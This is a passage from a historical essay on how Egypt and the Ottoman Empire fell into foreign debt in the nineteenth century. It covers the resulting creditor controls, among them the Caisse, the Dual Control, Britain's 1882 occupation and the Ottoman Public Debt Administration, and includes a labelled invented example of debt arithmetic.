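This gives about 12.9 per cent. Over thirty years Egypt would have paid £28.6 million, four times what it received. The same calculation for the 1864 loan gives about 9.5 per cent, so borrowing became more expensive after the boom.

Stephen Cave, a British minister who examined Egypt's accounts in 1876, reported that no Egyptian loan cost less than 12 per cent a year and that the railway loan of 1866 cost 26.9 per cent. These figures include repayments of principal, which made up much of the railway loan's cost because it had to be repaid within eight years.

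The sultan could have slowed the borrowing. In November 1869 he forbade Ismail to borrow abroad without his consent, and the next loan, in 1870, was a private one secured on Ismail's estates. A decree of 10 June 1873 lifted the restriction. According to Lutsky, Ismail signed for the £32 million loan the following day. He wanted the money mainly to pay off short-term Treasury bonds, known as the floating debt. After this loan, payments to creditors took almost two-thirds of the state's revenue.

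### The canal

Some of the debt came from the Suez Canal rather than cotton. In 1854 Said gave his friend Ferdinand de Lesseps, a French diplomat, a concession to dig the canal from the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. Egypt provided the land and quarries free and agreed to supply at least four-fifths of the labourers. Said subscribed for 64,000 shares in the canal company, and when de Lesseps could not sell all the rest, he assigned Said another 112,000. This gave Said 44 per cent of the company for 88 million francs (about £3.5 million), which he borrowed to pay.

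Ismail banned forced labour on the canal in 1863, and the company demanded compensation. The two sides accepted the French emperor, Napoleon III, as arbitrator, although his wife was de Lesseps's cousin. In 1864 he awarded the company 84 million francs, including 30 million for returning land that Egypt had given it for free. The canal opened in 1869 with weeks of festivities paid for by the Egyptian treasury. By then, the canal had cost Egypt about £16 million.

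### Why the debt outgrew the revenue

The burden of a debt depends on its size relative to the revenue that must pay for it. Let *b* be the debt divided by one year's revenue, *r* the interest rate, *g* the growth rate of revenue, and *s* the budget surplus before interest, as a share of revenue. Then:

next year's *b* = this year's *b* × (1 + *r*) / (1 + *g*) − *s*

If the government runs no surplus before interest (*s* = 0), its debt grows relative to revenue whenever the interest rate exceeds revenue growth. To keep the ratio steady, it needs a surplus of *b* × (*r* − *g*) / (1 + *g*). A state that owes nine times its revenue, pays 10 per cent interest and has revenue growth of 4 per cent must set aside about 52 per cent of its revenue to stop the ratio from rising.

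In 1863, Egypt's debts, including short-term ones, were between one and two years' revenue. By 1876 it owed about £94 million, according to Cromer's *Modern Egypt* (1908), or roughly nine years' revenue. Revenue grew by about 12 per cent a year from 1861, before the boom, to 1875, which nearly matched the cost of the loans. But from the peak of the boom in 1864 to 1875, it grew by less than 4 per cent a year. A lender who assumed that the growth of the boom years would continue could have thought Egypt a fair risk.

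An invented example shows how a fall in export prices can make a debt unaffordable. A government has revenue of £10 million, of which £6 million depends on the price of one export. It spends £5 million on administration and owes £40 million at 8 per cent. It spends the £1.8 million left after interest on new public works. Then the export price falls by 40 per cent and stays there, and the government stops the works. At the end of the first bad year, £10 million of the debt falls due, and lenders will renew it only at 14 per cent. They charge the same rate for any new borrowing.

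| Invented figures, £ millions | Before the fall | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Administration | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Interest | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Balance | +1.8 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −1.5 |
| Debt at year's end | 40.0 | 40.6 | 41.9 | 43.3 |
| Debt divided by revenue | 4.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 |

Most of the rise in the last row comes in the first year, because the government's revenue has shrunk. It borrows hardly anything that year. Cutting administrative spending by an eighth would close the gap. If the government borrows instead, it needs to cut that spending by about a quarter a year later.

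Ismail raised money at home by giving up future taxes. Under the mukabala law of 1871, landowners who paid six years' land tax in advance would have their tax halved permanently. The government hoped to collect about £27 million, but would lose about £2.5 million a year in revenue from the mid-1880s. Meanwhile, the payments counted as revenue, so the state looked richer than it was.

### The share sale, Cave's mission and default

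In the autumn of 1875 the Ottoman government failed to pay its creditors in full, and investors sold Egyptian bonds too. Ismail needed cash, so he offered his canal shares for sale. On 25 November the British prime minister, Benjamin Disraeli, bought them for about £4 million, which he borrowed from the banker Lionel de Rothschild. The purchase made the British government the canal company's largest shareholder. Receipts that Shaw found in the Rothschild archive suggest that the bank immediately used the money to pay off some of Ismail's debts to other banks.

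Ismail had also asked Britain for two experts to work under his finance minister. *İngiliz Belgelerine Göre Stephen Cave’in Mısır Özel Misyonu* (Bay, 2024) uses British Foreign Office papers to describe the mission Britain sent instead. The government replied that the posts were too vaguely defined and sent Cave, supposedly to settle the details. When Cave reached Cairo in December, he asked for all the state's financial records. Ismail resisted, fearing that other powers would demand the same and that the sultan would object. Cave offered British help with the floating debt and warned London that Britain would lose its influence in Egypt if Ismail solved his problems without British help.

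Cave's report described a government that seemed solvent if its floating debt was ignored. In April 1876 The Spectator worked through his figures. Revenue was £10.8 million, and about £1.8 million remained after administration, the tribute to the sultan, the regular loans and some smaller charges. But Ismail also owed at least £18.2 million on short-term bonds that cost about 24 per cent a year, or £4.4 million. This left him nearly £2.6 million short every year, and he could cover the gap only by issuing more bonds at the same rate. The magazine thought Egypt could easily bear a debt of £72 million at 4 per cent. But only a great power could borrow at that rate, so Egypt needed one to step in to make its debt affordable.

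The British government published the report on 3 April, and Egyptian bond prices fell at once. On 8 April Ismail suspended payment on his Treasury bonds. In May he set up the Caisse, a debt commission to receive revenue for the creditors.

Bay argues that the British government deliberately used the report to turn a slow bankruptcy into a sudden one. The telegrams show that Cave saw Egypt's trouble as an opportunity for Britain. But Ismail himself asked for the report to be published in full, the Chancellor of the Exchequer told the House of Commons on 31 March, according to Hansard. He may have had little choice, since remarks by Disraeli and the Chancellor had already given the impression that Egypt's finances were bad. Publication probably determined only the week of the default, because with bonds at 24 per cent and no new lender, Ismail could not have put it off for long.

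Even the total owed depended on the settlement. Cave had put the debt at about £80 million, including three nearly repaid loans, but a decree of May 1876 put it at £91 million. According to Hansard, he told Parliament that converting the old debts into new bonds would cost £7 million under the decree's scheme, compared with £2 million under his own. Most of the £7 million was a bonus for holders of Treasury bonds.

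### How much the cotton boom explains

More than four-fifths of the foreign loans, by nominal value, came after 1865, but falling cotton prices alone do not explain the debt. Even in its worst year, 1867, revenue was almost twice its 1861 level. The boom started the borrowing by bringing bankers to Alexandria and making the early loans fairly cheap, while Ismail began projects too large for revenue to cover even in the best years.

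Historians and officials have disagreed about where the later money went. Cromer, who served as a commissioner of the debt before he governed Egypt for Britain, wrote that Ismail squandered all of it except the £16 million for the canal. But according to Cave's balance sheet, which Cromer quotes in a footnote, Egypt raised £94.3 million in revenue from 1864 to 1875 and spent £97.2 million on administration, tribute, public works and some doubtful projects. The proceeds of the loans, apart from the canal money, went on interest and repayments. Lutsky used the same figures to blame the bankers, and counted some £22 million of the debt as money that Egypt never received.

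Both readings depend on how one matches money to expenses. If Ismail had spent less of his revenue on other things, he could have paid more of the interest without borrowing. Landes's accounts also show far larger deficits in the 1860s than Cave's totals suggest. Cave got his figures from Egyptian officials who would not let a European into the Treasury.

Some of the spending was hard to avoid. Cattle plague killed about nine-tenths of Egypt's cattle early in Ismail's reign, and the flood of 1863 and two years of low water damaged the harvests, so the country had to import animals, machinery and grain. Other spending produced lasting assets, including more than 1,400 kilometres of railway, although contractors overcharged. Lutsky says Egypt paid over £2.5 million for harbour works at Alexandria that were worth £1.5 million. Country Studies' *Khedive Ismail, 1863-79* notes that American consuls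 took a milder view of Ismail than British administrators did, because much of the money had gone into infrastructure.

The canal accounts for about a sixth of the £94 million, and the gap between the loans' face value and the cash Egypt received accounts for more than a fifth. The rest of the damage came from high interest, which made each year's deficit larger than the last. Ismail's overspending started the deficits, and the lenders' terms made them very hard to stop.

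Like Egypt, Peru defaulted after an export boom. Its export was guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, which European farmers bought as fertiliser. The Peruvian state owned the deposits, and by the 1860s they supplied most of its revenue. In 1870 and 1872 it borrowed heavily in London against future guano sales, largely to build railways, although the best deposits were running out. It stopped paying in 1876, the same year as Egypt. Unlike Egypt, Peru was not occupied by a creditor power, but it lost territory in a war with Chile, and around 1890 it settled with its bondholders by handing over the state railways for 66 years.

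## European officials inside the Egyptian government after 1876

When Khedive Ismail stopped paying his Treasury bonds in April 1876, his foreign creditors had claims on Egypt's taxes but no officials in Cairo to receive them. Within three years Europeans ran the ministries of finance and public works, and in 1882 a British army occupied the country. At first the creditors' representatives handled only the pledged taxes, but they kept asking for more control because the yield of those taxes depended on how the rest of the government was run.

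### The Caisse

A decree of 2 May 1876 created the Caisse, on terms that Ismail had agreed with a group of French bankers. Under its provisions, as set out in Bay's *Mısır’da İflas ve Finansal Kontrol* (2024), foreign governments chose the commissioners, and the khedive formally appointed them for five years. Pledged revenue went directly to the commissioners, who used it to pay the creditors and could not lend it or trade with it.

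Two other clauses gave the commissioners a say in policy. The government needed the consent of most of them to change a pledged tax in any way that could reduce its yield. It also promised not to borrow again except for an urgent national need, and then only with their consent. A second decree, on 7 May, pledged about £5.8 million a year from state revenue, which Ismail put at £10 million, plus a contribution from his estates. Six years before any invasion, Egypt could no longer freely cut the taxes that supplied more than half its revenue.

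In *Modern Egypt*, Cromer, who joined the commission in 1877, gives an example of its reach. When customs receipts at Suez fell suddenly, the commissioners asked why the port had a new customs director. Ismail had ordered the previous director to pay the money to him. When the man objected that this was illegal because only a receipt signed by a commissioner was valid, Ismail sent him to a remote part of Sudan. The commissioners insisted on seeing him, and after several months he appeared at their office.

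France, Italy and Austria-Hungary named the first three commissioners, but Britain refused to name one. In March its foreign secretary, Lord Derby, had told the French ambassador that commissioners with real authority would be the actual rulers of Egypt, and that commissioners who could only watch would give the creditors no real protection.

The British government also disliked the terms because they treated the long-term loans, held mainly in London, the same as the short-term debt, held mainly in Paris. Bay suspects that Britain also did not want to join any system in which it was not the sole authority.

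### The Dual Control

The bondholders sent George Goschen, a British politician whose family's bank had issued some of the loans, to renegotiate the debt alongside a French colleague, Edmond Joubert. A decree of 18 November 1876 reduced the interest on the main part of the debt from 7 to 6 per cent. It also created two Controllers-General, a Briton to supervise revenue and a Frenchman to supervise spending, an arrangement known as the Dual Control. A board with a European majority took over the railways and the port of Alexandria.

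Derby told Ismail that the British government accepted no responsibility for these appointments but did not object to them. The government again declined to name a commissioner of the debt, so at Ismail's request Goschen chose Cromer, then called Evelyn Baring.

The new settlement assumed revenue of £10.5 million a year, which Cromer later thought far too high. A third of the railway's supposed £900,000 in net receipts did not exist, partly because the khedive's family and friends ordered special trains and never paid for them. In the year to July 1877, the taxes pledged to the main debt brought in £3.3 million instead of the expected £4.8 million.

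About £2 million in interest was due on 1 May 1878, but a month earlier the commissioners had only £500,000. According to Cromer, they would have preferred a default, because Ismail could find the money only by collecting taxes in advance. The French government insisted that he could pay, and the British government backed it because it wanted French goodwill at the coming Congress of Berlin, which was to settle the aftermath of the Russo-Turkish War. Two of Ismail's harshest officials toured the provinces with moneylenders, who bought the peasants' crops before the harvest. Some peasants sold their grain at 50 piastres a measure, when a month later it was worth 120. The last instalment reached the commissioners a few hours before the deadline.

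### European ministers, 1878–1879

By then Ismail had accepted a full inquiry into his finances, whose members included the commissioners of the debt. In their first report, in August 1878, the members of the inquiry blamed his unlimited authority and asked him to live on a fixed allowance, govern through responsible ministers and give up his family's estates. The family held 916,000 acres, more than half already mortgaged.

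Ismail accepted in a speech declaring that Egypt was now part of Europe. Nubar Pasha, soon to be prime minister, had written it. Rivers Wilson, a British Treasury official, became minister of finance, and Ernest de Blignières, the French commissioner at the Caisse, became minister of public works. Unlike the Controllers, who had few executive powers, these two men ran Egyptian departments and voted in a cabinet that decided by majority.

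Nubar and Wilson wanted to keep Ismail out of cabinet meetings. Yet the British government warned him that he would bear a grave responsibility if the new system failed, especially in collecting taxes. Ismail replied that in a constitutional government the ministers, not the head of state, were responsible. Cromer called this sophistry, but Ismail had a point, because the British and French governments wanted him to use his authority to support decisions he could not make.

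Few Egyptians would obey the cabinet without Ismail's authority. To save money, the ministers put many army officers on half-pay before settling their unpaid salaries. The war minister then called about 2,000 officers to Cairo to hand in their weapons, where 500 more were already waiting. On 18 February 1879 a crowd of them pulled Nubar and Wilson from their carriages and shut them in the finance ministry. Ismail drove there with the British consul-general and ordered the officers to leave, and they did. Nubar then resigned.

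### The removal of Ismail

In April Ismail dismissed the European ministers too and appointed an Egyptian cabinet under Sharif Pasha. The cabinet had the support of the large landowners and officials whom EzzelArab (2000), in *Nineteenth Century Expressions of Economic Nationalism in Egypt*, calls the traditional elites. They had their own plan for paying off the debt, and some called for a national bank on the European model.

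They were also protecting their wealth. The commission of inquiry was about to declare Egypt bankrupt and cancel the tax reductions that landowners had bought under the mukabala law. It also wanted to raise the tax on a privileged class of estates, which paid an average of 30 piastres an acre, compared with 116 for other land. According to EzzelArab, the national cabinet tried to carry out its plan but failed for lack of money.

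Britain and France demanded the return of the European ministers, and Ismail refused. After Germany also protested against his conduct, the British and French governments, which had no legal authority over the khedive, advised him to abdicate. He appealed to the sultan, who was still his formal superior, but Britain and France got the sultan to depose him in June 1879.

Ismail's son Tewfik succeeded him, and the Dual Control returned with Cromer and de Blignières as Controllers. They no longer ran departments, but they sat in the cabinet and could advise it on any financial matter. The Egyptian government could not dismiss them without British and French consent, so it now failed the second test of effective sovereignty as well as the first.

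### The Law of Liquidation

The Law of Liquidation of 17 July 1880 was meant to settle the debt permanently. It reduced the interest on the main debt to 4 per cent and divided Egypt's revenue between the Caisse and the government. Bay, drawing on the British official Alfred Milner, describes the two shares as almost equal but subject to very different rules. The government had to make up any shortfall in the Caisse's share but had no right to any surplus, so it carried most of the risk of a bad year.

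Egyptian creditors did worse than foreign ones. By official estimates, the state owed £9.5 million to landowners who had actually paid the mukabala. The law gave them £150,000 a year for fifty years, or about 1.6 per cent of that sum annually. Because the European powers had agreed to the law, Egypt could not amend it alone.

### The Urabi movement and the budget

The next challenge came from the army, where Colonel Ahmad Urabi, the son of a village headman, spoke for Egyptian-born officers who resented army cuts and the promotion of Turks and Circassians over them. In February 1881 a mutiny forced Tewfik to dismiss his war minister. On 9 September Urabi led troops to the Abdin Palace in Cairo and demanded a new cabinet, a representative chamber and an army of 18,000 men. Tewfik gave way, and Sharif became prime minister again. Urabi's followers soon included landowners, officials and journalists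 who objected to European control, though EzzelArab considers the movement's leaders and aims distinct from those of the 1879 movement.

Egypt had had a parliamentary chamber since 1866, but it had normally done what Ismail wanted. In 1877 it even agreed that the government could stop paying interest on a loan he had forced Egyptians to make. But the chamber that met in December 1881 claimed the right to vote on the budget. It excluded the tribute to the sultan and the debt payments from this claim, so it sought control over only the revenue that the Law of Liquidation had left to the government.

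The British and French representatives opposed even this, although the creditors had no legal claim to the government's share of the revenue. The Controllers advised ministers on this money and would lose their influence over it if deputies decided the spending. They also feared that the chamber would spend more on the army and dismiss European officials, and that debt payments would eventually suffer.

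In January 1882 Britain and France sent a Joint Note promising to support Tewfik against threats to his position. Léon Gambetta, the French prime minister, had drafted it and tied it closely to the dispute over the budget. The note led many Egyptians to expect an invasion, and the chamber demanded a change of ministry. Sharif, who had wanted a compromise, left office. In February a new cabinet, with Urabi as war minister, accepted the chamber's claim over the budget. De Blignières resigned as Controller.

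### Bombardment and invasion

In May British and French warships arrived at Alexandria, and the two governments demanded that Urabi leave Egypt. The cabinet resigned, but Tewfik soon had to reinstate Urabi. On 11 June a riot in Alexandria killed about fifty Europeans and a larger number of Egyptians.

The Egyptian army was strengthening the city's forts, and the British admiral, Beauchamp Seymour, demanded that it stop. The French refused to take part in an attack. On 11 July Seymour bombarded the forts, and fire then destroyed much of the city. Tewfik put himself under British protection, while Urabi went on fighting. Britain asked France, Italy and the sultan for help but did not get it. British troops seized the canal in August and defeated Urabi at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September. A court sentenced Urabi to death, but Tewfik commuted the sentence to exile in Ceylon.

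### Rule by advisers

Britain occupied Egypt without annexing it. The country remained an Ottoman province and its dynasty kept the throne (Daly, 2008, *The British occupation, 1882–1922*). Britain abolished the Dual Control, in which France had held an equal share. In September 1883 Cromer returned to Cairo as the British agent and consul-general, a title that formally made him one of several foreign diplomats.

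British officials called advisers worked beside Egyptian ministers. The most important was the financial adviser, who attended cabinet meetings. The cabinet could make no financial decision without his consent. Ministers signed the orders and answered for them in public.

The limits of Egyptian ministers' freedom became clear in January 1884. Rebels had defeated the Egyptian army in Sudan, and the British government wanted Egypt to withdraw. The British foreign secretary, Lord Granville, told Cromer that ministers must follow British advice on important questions or give up their posts. Sharif, who was prime minister again, resigned with his colleagues rather than agree to the withdrawal. Nubar formed a cabinet that accepted it, and Egypt was now an example of informal empire in the strict sense.

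The Caisse remained in place after the invasion and restricted the British too. Cromer complained that foreign powers had devised checks on a bad government and now used them to obstruct a better one. In 1896 a majority of the commissioners advanced money from the Caisse's reserve for a campaign in Sudan. The French and Russian members objected, and the mixed courts, which heard cases between Egyptians and foreigners, ordered the Egyptian government to repay the money. Britain lent Egypt £800,000 instead.

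### Why Britain occupied Egypt

In *Africa and the Victorians* (1961), written with Alice Denny, Robinson and Gallagher gave the best-known explanation for Britain's military intervention in Egypt. In their account, British ministers did not want Egyptian territory. Foreign pressure had weakened the khedive's government until it collapsed, French initiatives drew Britain in, and ministers reluctantly sent an army to protect the canal, the short route to India. The Victorian Web quotes their remark that even Disraeli and Salisbury, who had made Queen Victoria Empress of India, had no ambition to turn Egypt into another India.

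William Gladstone, the British prime minister in 1882, seems an unlikely leader to have invaded Egypt. According to Shock, in *Gladstone's Invasion of Egypt, 1882*, he had taken office two years earlier after condemning his predecessors for putting national interest above justice. Cromer defended the invasion by arguing that Britain could not let another power's troops occupy Egypt, and so had to go in alone once the sultan, France and Italy were ruled out. But he took for granted that Egypt needed a foreign occupation.

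Hopkins argues in *The Victorians and Africa* that the causes of Britain's intervention lay in Britain itself, which had large and growing interests in Egypt. Both Conservative and Liberal governments, he argues, had upheld those interests since the bankruptcy of 1876. He rejects the claims that Britain acted reluctantly and that it followed France's lead.

The dispute is over whether events in Cairo or in London were decisive, and whether ministers cared more about the canal or about money. *Decisions for Empire* (Mulligan, 2020) re-examines the cabinet's decisions of June and July 1882 and finds that two ministers, Lord Hartington and Lord Northbrook, worked together in June to overturn the policy of Gladstone and Granville. Both thought Egypt important to the security of the empire. The Alexandria riot helped them by turning Liberal members of Parliament towards intervention. These findings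 support Robinson and Gallagher on the motive, although they show how much depended on politics in London. They are less useful for explaining why Britain had opposed the chamber in January.

The strategic explanation would be stronger if cabinet papers from before the bombardment showed ministers worrying specifically about the canal, and if people other than the consuls and Controllers, whose positions were at risk, had reported a general breakdown of order. The timing is also a problem, because the riot came after the Joint Note and the arrival of the warships, so intervention may have caused some of the disorder that was supposed to justify it. Alexandria is also more than a hundred miles from the canal, which Urabi left open until British forces seized it.

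The best evidence for the financial explanation would be ministers citing the debt or British trade when they rejected compromise with the chamber, or changing their policy after bondholders or merchants lobbied them. Gladstone owned Egyptian bonds, but this does not prove that they influenced him. Britain's earlier conduct is evidence against any simple version in which bondholders dictated its policy. It refused to join the Caisse in 1876, and it pressed for the payment of May 1878 to please France.

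Hopkins's case is strongest on the budget dispute. In January 1882 the canal was open, the creditors were receiving their interest, and the chamber had promised to leave the debt payments alone. Britain still helped oppose the chamber's claim over the budget. Financial control therefore seems to better explain how the confrontation began, while fears for the empire's security better explain why the cabinet agreed to send an army that summer.

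## The Ottoman Empire: taxes collected by foreign creditors

The Ottoman government, Egypt's formal overlord, defaulted on its foreign debt in October 1875, six months before Khedive Ismail stopped paying his Treasury bonds. From 1881 foreign bondholders collected several of the empire's taxes through their own organisation, the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (OPDA). No creditor power occupied the empire in response to the default, and the sultan kept his army, his ministers and his foreign policy.

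### Borrowing from 1854

Ottoman officials resisted foreign loans for years because they feared a missed payment would bring foreign intervention. In August 1850 the British ambassador, Stratford Canning, urged the sultan to borrow to pay for promised reforms, but the sultan and his senior officials were unwilling, according to Geyikdağı's *Foreign Investment in the Ottoman Empire*. That year the chief minister, Reşid Pasha, signed for a loan of 55 million francs (about £2.2 million). He soon lost office, and the government cancelled the contract.

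The government had few other ways to raise money. *Ottoman Borrowing in the Pre-OPDA Period*, a chapter of Birdal's *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt* (2010), describes how the capitulations limited almost every tax on trade and prevented the state from setting up monopolies except in salt and tobacco. After an 1838 treaty, foreigners paid 3 per cent to move goods within the empire, while local merchants paid 8 per cent. So even before its first loan, the government could collect little of the revenue that growing trade might have brought.

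The Crimean War, in which Britain and France fought beside the Ottomans against Russia, overcame the officials' reluctance. In 1854 the government borrowed £3 million by selling bonds at 80 per cent of their face value. The loan cost it 7.9 per cent a year, about half what bankers in Constantinople were charging. As security, the government pledged the annual tribute from Egypt, which the Egyptian governor paid directly into the Bank of England. Britain and France guaranteed a second loan, of £5 million, in 1855. With that guarantee, investors paid £102.6 for each £100 bond, although it carried only 4 per cent interest.

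Britain and France wanted the 1855 loan spent on the war and sent commissioners to check that it was, but they had little effect. *Ottoman financial integration with Europe* (Eldem, 2005) describes the early Western attempts at control as sporadic and inconsequential.

Without the guarantee, credit became more expensive. By 1860 the issue price had fallen to 62.5 per cent of face value and the true interest rate was 9.6 per cent. A loan through the French banker Jules Mirès failed that year because the French government would not allow trading in the bonds on the Paris exchange. The Ottoman government printed paper money instead, until a gold lira nominally worth 100 piastres cost 400 in paper. In 1862 it borrowed £8 million to withdraw the notes.

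Eldem dates the start of a second, much more intense phase of borrowing to 1863. The government covered its deficits with short-term advances from local bankers, then took out a foreign loan to repay them. Birdal describes the foreign loans as little more than a series of these refinancings. At first this saved money, since foreign lenders charged less than local bankers. But the deficits continued, so the total to refinance grew with each loan, and the government had already pledged its best revenues to earlier lenders. In 1874 it sold £40 million of 5 per cent bonds at an average of 43.5 per cent of their face value, so it was paying about 11.5 per cent interest on the money it received.

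Lenders also could not find out what the government earned. Provincial officials understated their revenue and overstated their spending so that Constantinople would leave them more money. Two British investigators reported in 1862 that the government itself had no accurate figures. To win confidence for the loan of 1874, the government let a commission of thirteen, only three of them officials, approve its budget. It also promised to have the Imperial Ottoman Bank, an Anglo-French company with a monopoly on issuing banknotes, receive its taxes and make its payments. Many investors were unimpressed, because the government owed money to the bankers on the commission, who would gain from a new loan.

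### The default of 1875

In 1875 harvests failed in several provinces, floods followed, and a revolt broke out in the Balkans. Debt payments were taking more than half the government's revenue. When the government tried to borrow again, potential lenders suggested an issue price of about 34 per cent of face value. On 6 October the chief minister, Mahmud Nedim Pasha, announced that the government would pay only half the interest due on its foreign loans. In April 1876 it stopped paying altogether, except on the loan that Britain and France had guaranteed.

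The bondholders could not agree on a response. Those whose loans were secured on the Egyptian tribute made a separate deal in 1877 and accepted less interest. This freed enough of the tribute to secure a new loan of 5 million lira (about £4.5 million), which helped the government fight another war with Russia. In November 1879 a group of local bankers and the Imperial Ottoman Bank, to whom the government owed 8.8 million lira, gained the right to collect six taxes for ten years. Foreign bondholders protested that the government had already pledged some of these taxes to them.

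By then the government had strong reasons to settle. It had lost the war, and in 1878 the Congress of Berlin had recommended that its debts be managed by an international commission, whose members the creditors' governments would have appointed. A body of private creditors seemed less dangerous. A settlement would also reopen the European loan market, which the government needed. In early 1881 even the palace cooks were on strike over unpaid wages.

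### The Decree of Muharrem

The settlement was an Ottoman decree, issued on 20 December 1881 and named after the Muslim month of Muharrem. It covered all the foreign loans except the guaranteed loan and those secured on the Egyptian tribute. Birdal puts the amount in default at £252.8 million, about eleven times the official estimate of state revenue for 1874–75. The decree reduced this by 58 per cent, to £106.4 million, and ceded a group of taxes to the creditors until the debt was repaid.

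The first 590,000 lira each year went to the local bankers and the Imperial Ottoman Bank. Four-fifths of the rest paid interest to the other bondholders, and one-fifth redeemed their bonds. The interest rate could range from 1 to 4 per cent, depending on what the taxes yielded. The bondholders received less in a bad year, so they had a reason to make the taxes yield more. In Egypt, by contrast, the Law of Liquidation made the government cover any shortfall in the creditors' share.

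The decree also made another default harder. Before 1881 the government could negotiate separately with each group of bondholders, because each had its own security. The decree put all the ceded revenue into one fund, in which bondholders of every major nationality had a stake. Lawyers and diplomats disagreed about whether breaching the decree would justify military intervention, but a French member of the OPDA's council thought it would entitle the powers to intervene at once.

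### The council, its taxes and its staff

The OPDA's council had seven members. Two represented French bondholders, one represented the British and Dutch, and the Germans, Austrians and Italians had one each. The Ottoman government appointed the seventh. Bondholders' associations and banks chose most of the foreign members, whereas governments appointed the members of the Egyptian Caisse and the later Greek commission. The difference was smaller in practice, because European governments sometimes picked the bondholders' representatives.

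The sultan's government could send a commissioner to meetings and inspect the accounts, but it could not interfere in the OPDA's work. The council hired and dismissed its own staff, who counted as state officials while on duty. Disputes with the government went to four arbitrators, two from each side, who could choose a fifth.

The ceded revenues were the salt and tobacco monopolies, the stamp, spirits and fish taxes, and the tithe on silk in certain districts. The OPDA also received the tribute from Bulgaria and payments from Eastern Rumelia and Cyprus. Birdal says the government gave up more than a third of its revenue in 1881, but elsewhere puts the OPDA's receipts under the decree at only 13 per cent of state revenue in 1903–04 and 17 per cent in 1911. The 13 and 17 per cent figures exclude the many taxes that the government pledged to later loans and asked the OPDA to collect. In 1898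 the OPDA already collected over £1 million more from such taxes than from those in the decree.

Salt was the most profitable tax after tobacco. The OPDA sold salt through a state monopoly and had to compete with smugglers, who by some estimates sold half as much as the government did. The OPDA cut prices where smuggling was worst, opened depots beside railway stations and shipped salt from the Red Sea to India. The scale of smuggling became clear in 1892, when the government sent ships to patrol the Black Sea to keep out cholera. The patrols stopped the smugglers too, and the OPDA's salt revenue in the region rose by about half within a year. Şen, in *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)*, considers the salt monopoly flawed and limited despite its importance to the OPDA.

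Disease had ruined silkworm farming in the silk districts in the 1860s, so the OPDA had to revive the industry before it could tax it. On the advice of Louis Pasteur, it hired Kevork Torkomyan, an Ottoman Armenian trained in France, to teach growers how to raise healthy eggs. It also required growers to hold a licence and screened the eggs on sale. Its revenue from silk rose from 13,219 lira in 1881–82 to 131,217 in 1907–08, and silk revenue also grew in districts it did not control.

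Only 88 of the OPDA's 5,704 officers in its first year were foreigners. Edgar Vincent, who represented the British, Dutch and Belgian bondholders, wanted local people to collect the taxes. He thought nothing more dangerous than "to levy heavy taxes by means of foreigners", and cited the recent revolt in Egypt as a warning. The OPDA paid its staff adequately and on time, which the government often did not, and Vincent's colleagues estimated that each vacant post in Constantinople attracted about fifty applicants. By 1912 the OPDA employed more people than the Ottoman finance ministry.

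### The tobacco monopoly

The OPDA departed from its cautious methods with tobacco, which supplied about 35 per cent of its early revenue. In 1883 it leased the tobacco monopoly for thirty years to a new company, the Régie, owned by the Imperial Ottoman Bank and groups led by a Viennese bank and a Berlin bank. The Régie paid the OPDA 750,000 lira a year and shared any further profit with it and the government.

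Only the Régie could make cigarettes or sell tobacco within the empire. Between 300 and 450 private factories closed, leaving twelve, and many of their owners moved to Egypt and built up a cigarette industry there. Growers needed a licence, at least half a dönüm of land (about 460 square metres) and a plot that inspectors could see into. They could still sell to exporters, but the Régie bought the rest of the crop. The number of growers fell from 226,700 in 1882–83 to 101,300 five years later.

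The Régie paid growers little and charged smokers a lot, so both had reason to deal with smugglers. In 1890 legal sales were 6 million kilograms, while illegal sales were estimated at 12 or 13 million. The Régie increased its force of armed guards from 3,617 in 1887–88 to 6,701 ten years later. Birdal reports that contemporaries held the guards responsible for more than 20,000 deaths. Riots broke out in several tobacco-growing towns, and in Samsun most of the rioters were Greek growers.

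Sultan Abdülhamid II did little to help the company. His soldiers were reluctant to fight smugglers, and the courts often let smugglers off. In 1895 the government decided to disarm the company's guards. It cooperated more after the Young Turk revolution of 1908. In 1912, short of money during the Balkan War, it extended the Régie's lease in return for a loan. The Turkish republic abolished the company in 1925 but kept the monopoly for itself.

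Even the creditors gained little from the arrangement. The Régie paid the OPDA an average of about 762,000 lira a year from 1884 to 1914, only 12,000 more than the OPDA had collected in 1882–83 by taxing private factories. The tithe on tobacco crops did grow strongly after 1900, largely because foreign demand raised export prices.

### Imperial control or an agreed settlement

Those who see the OPDA as an instrument of imperial control can point to the pressure under which the government accepted it and to the help it gave foreign businesses as well as bondholders. Railway companies wanted a guaranteed minimum income for each kilometre of track, and the government pledged taxes from the districts along the line to provide it. The OPDA collected those taxes. Several council members were also directors of railway companies, and the council generally sided with the companies in disputes with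 the government.

Foreign companies invested about £64 million in the empire between 1882 and 1913 and took out about £54 million in profits. By 1914 only about 5 per cent of foreign direct investment was in industry. Eldem, quoted by Birdal, says that from the 1890s the empire's integration with Europe took a course "much akin to imperialism".

But there is also evidence that the Ottoman government wanted much of what the OPDA provided. Tuncer's *Leveraging Foreign Control* (2020) argues that foreign control restored the empire's credit because the government was willing and able to cooperate. The government gained cheap capital and help in containing powerful people in the provinces. Şen similarly describes the OPDA as a semi-autonomous part of the Ottoman government rather than a purely foreign body. Handing tax collection to outsiders also had a precedent. The state had long sold private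 contractors the right to collect taxes, and the sultan could let others take the blame for unpopular ones.

Birdal's figures show how far borrowing conditions improved.

| | Before the OPDA | With the OPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign loans, nominal value | £228.4 million | £151.0 million |
| Cash the government received | £122.7 million | £133.5 million |
| Cash per £100 owed | £54 | £88 |
| Average interest above that on British government bonds | 5.7 points | 2.1 points |
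| Net foreign direct investment per year | £0.5 million | £2.0 million |

The comparison with British bonds accounts for the general fall in interest rates but does not separate the effect of the OPDA from that of the debt reduction in the same year. Cutting the debt by more than half would have made the government a safer borrower whoever collected its taxes. But lenders clearly valued the OPDA itself, since it supervised the pledged revenue for 18 of the 25 loans after 1881. The government also spent more of the new money on lasting assets, and six of the loans paid for railways. Between 1889 and 1914, tithe revenue rose by 114 per cent in districts along the Anatolian Railway and by 63 per cent in the empire as a whole, although historians disagree about whether the extra revenue covered the government's payments to the railway company.

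Both readings can be true because, as in Krasner's account of debtor states, the government got cheaper loans by giving up control of taxes. It then borrowed again on these better terms and often pledged more taxes to do so, which extended the OPDA's reach with the government's consent.

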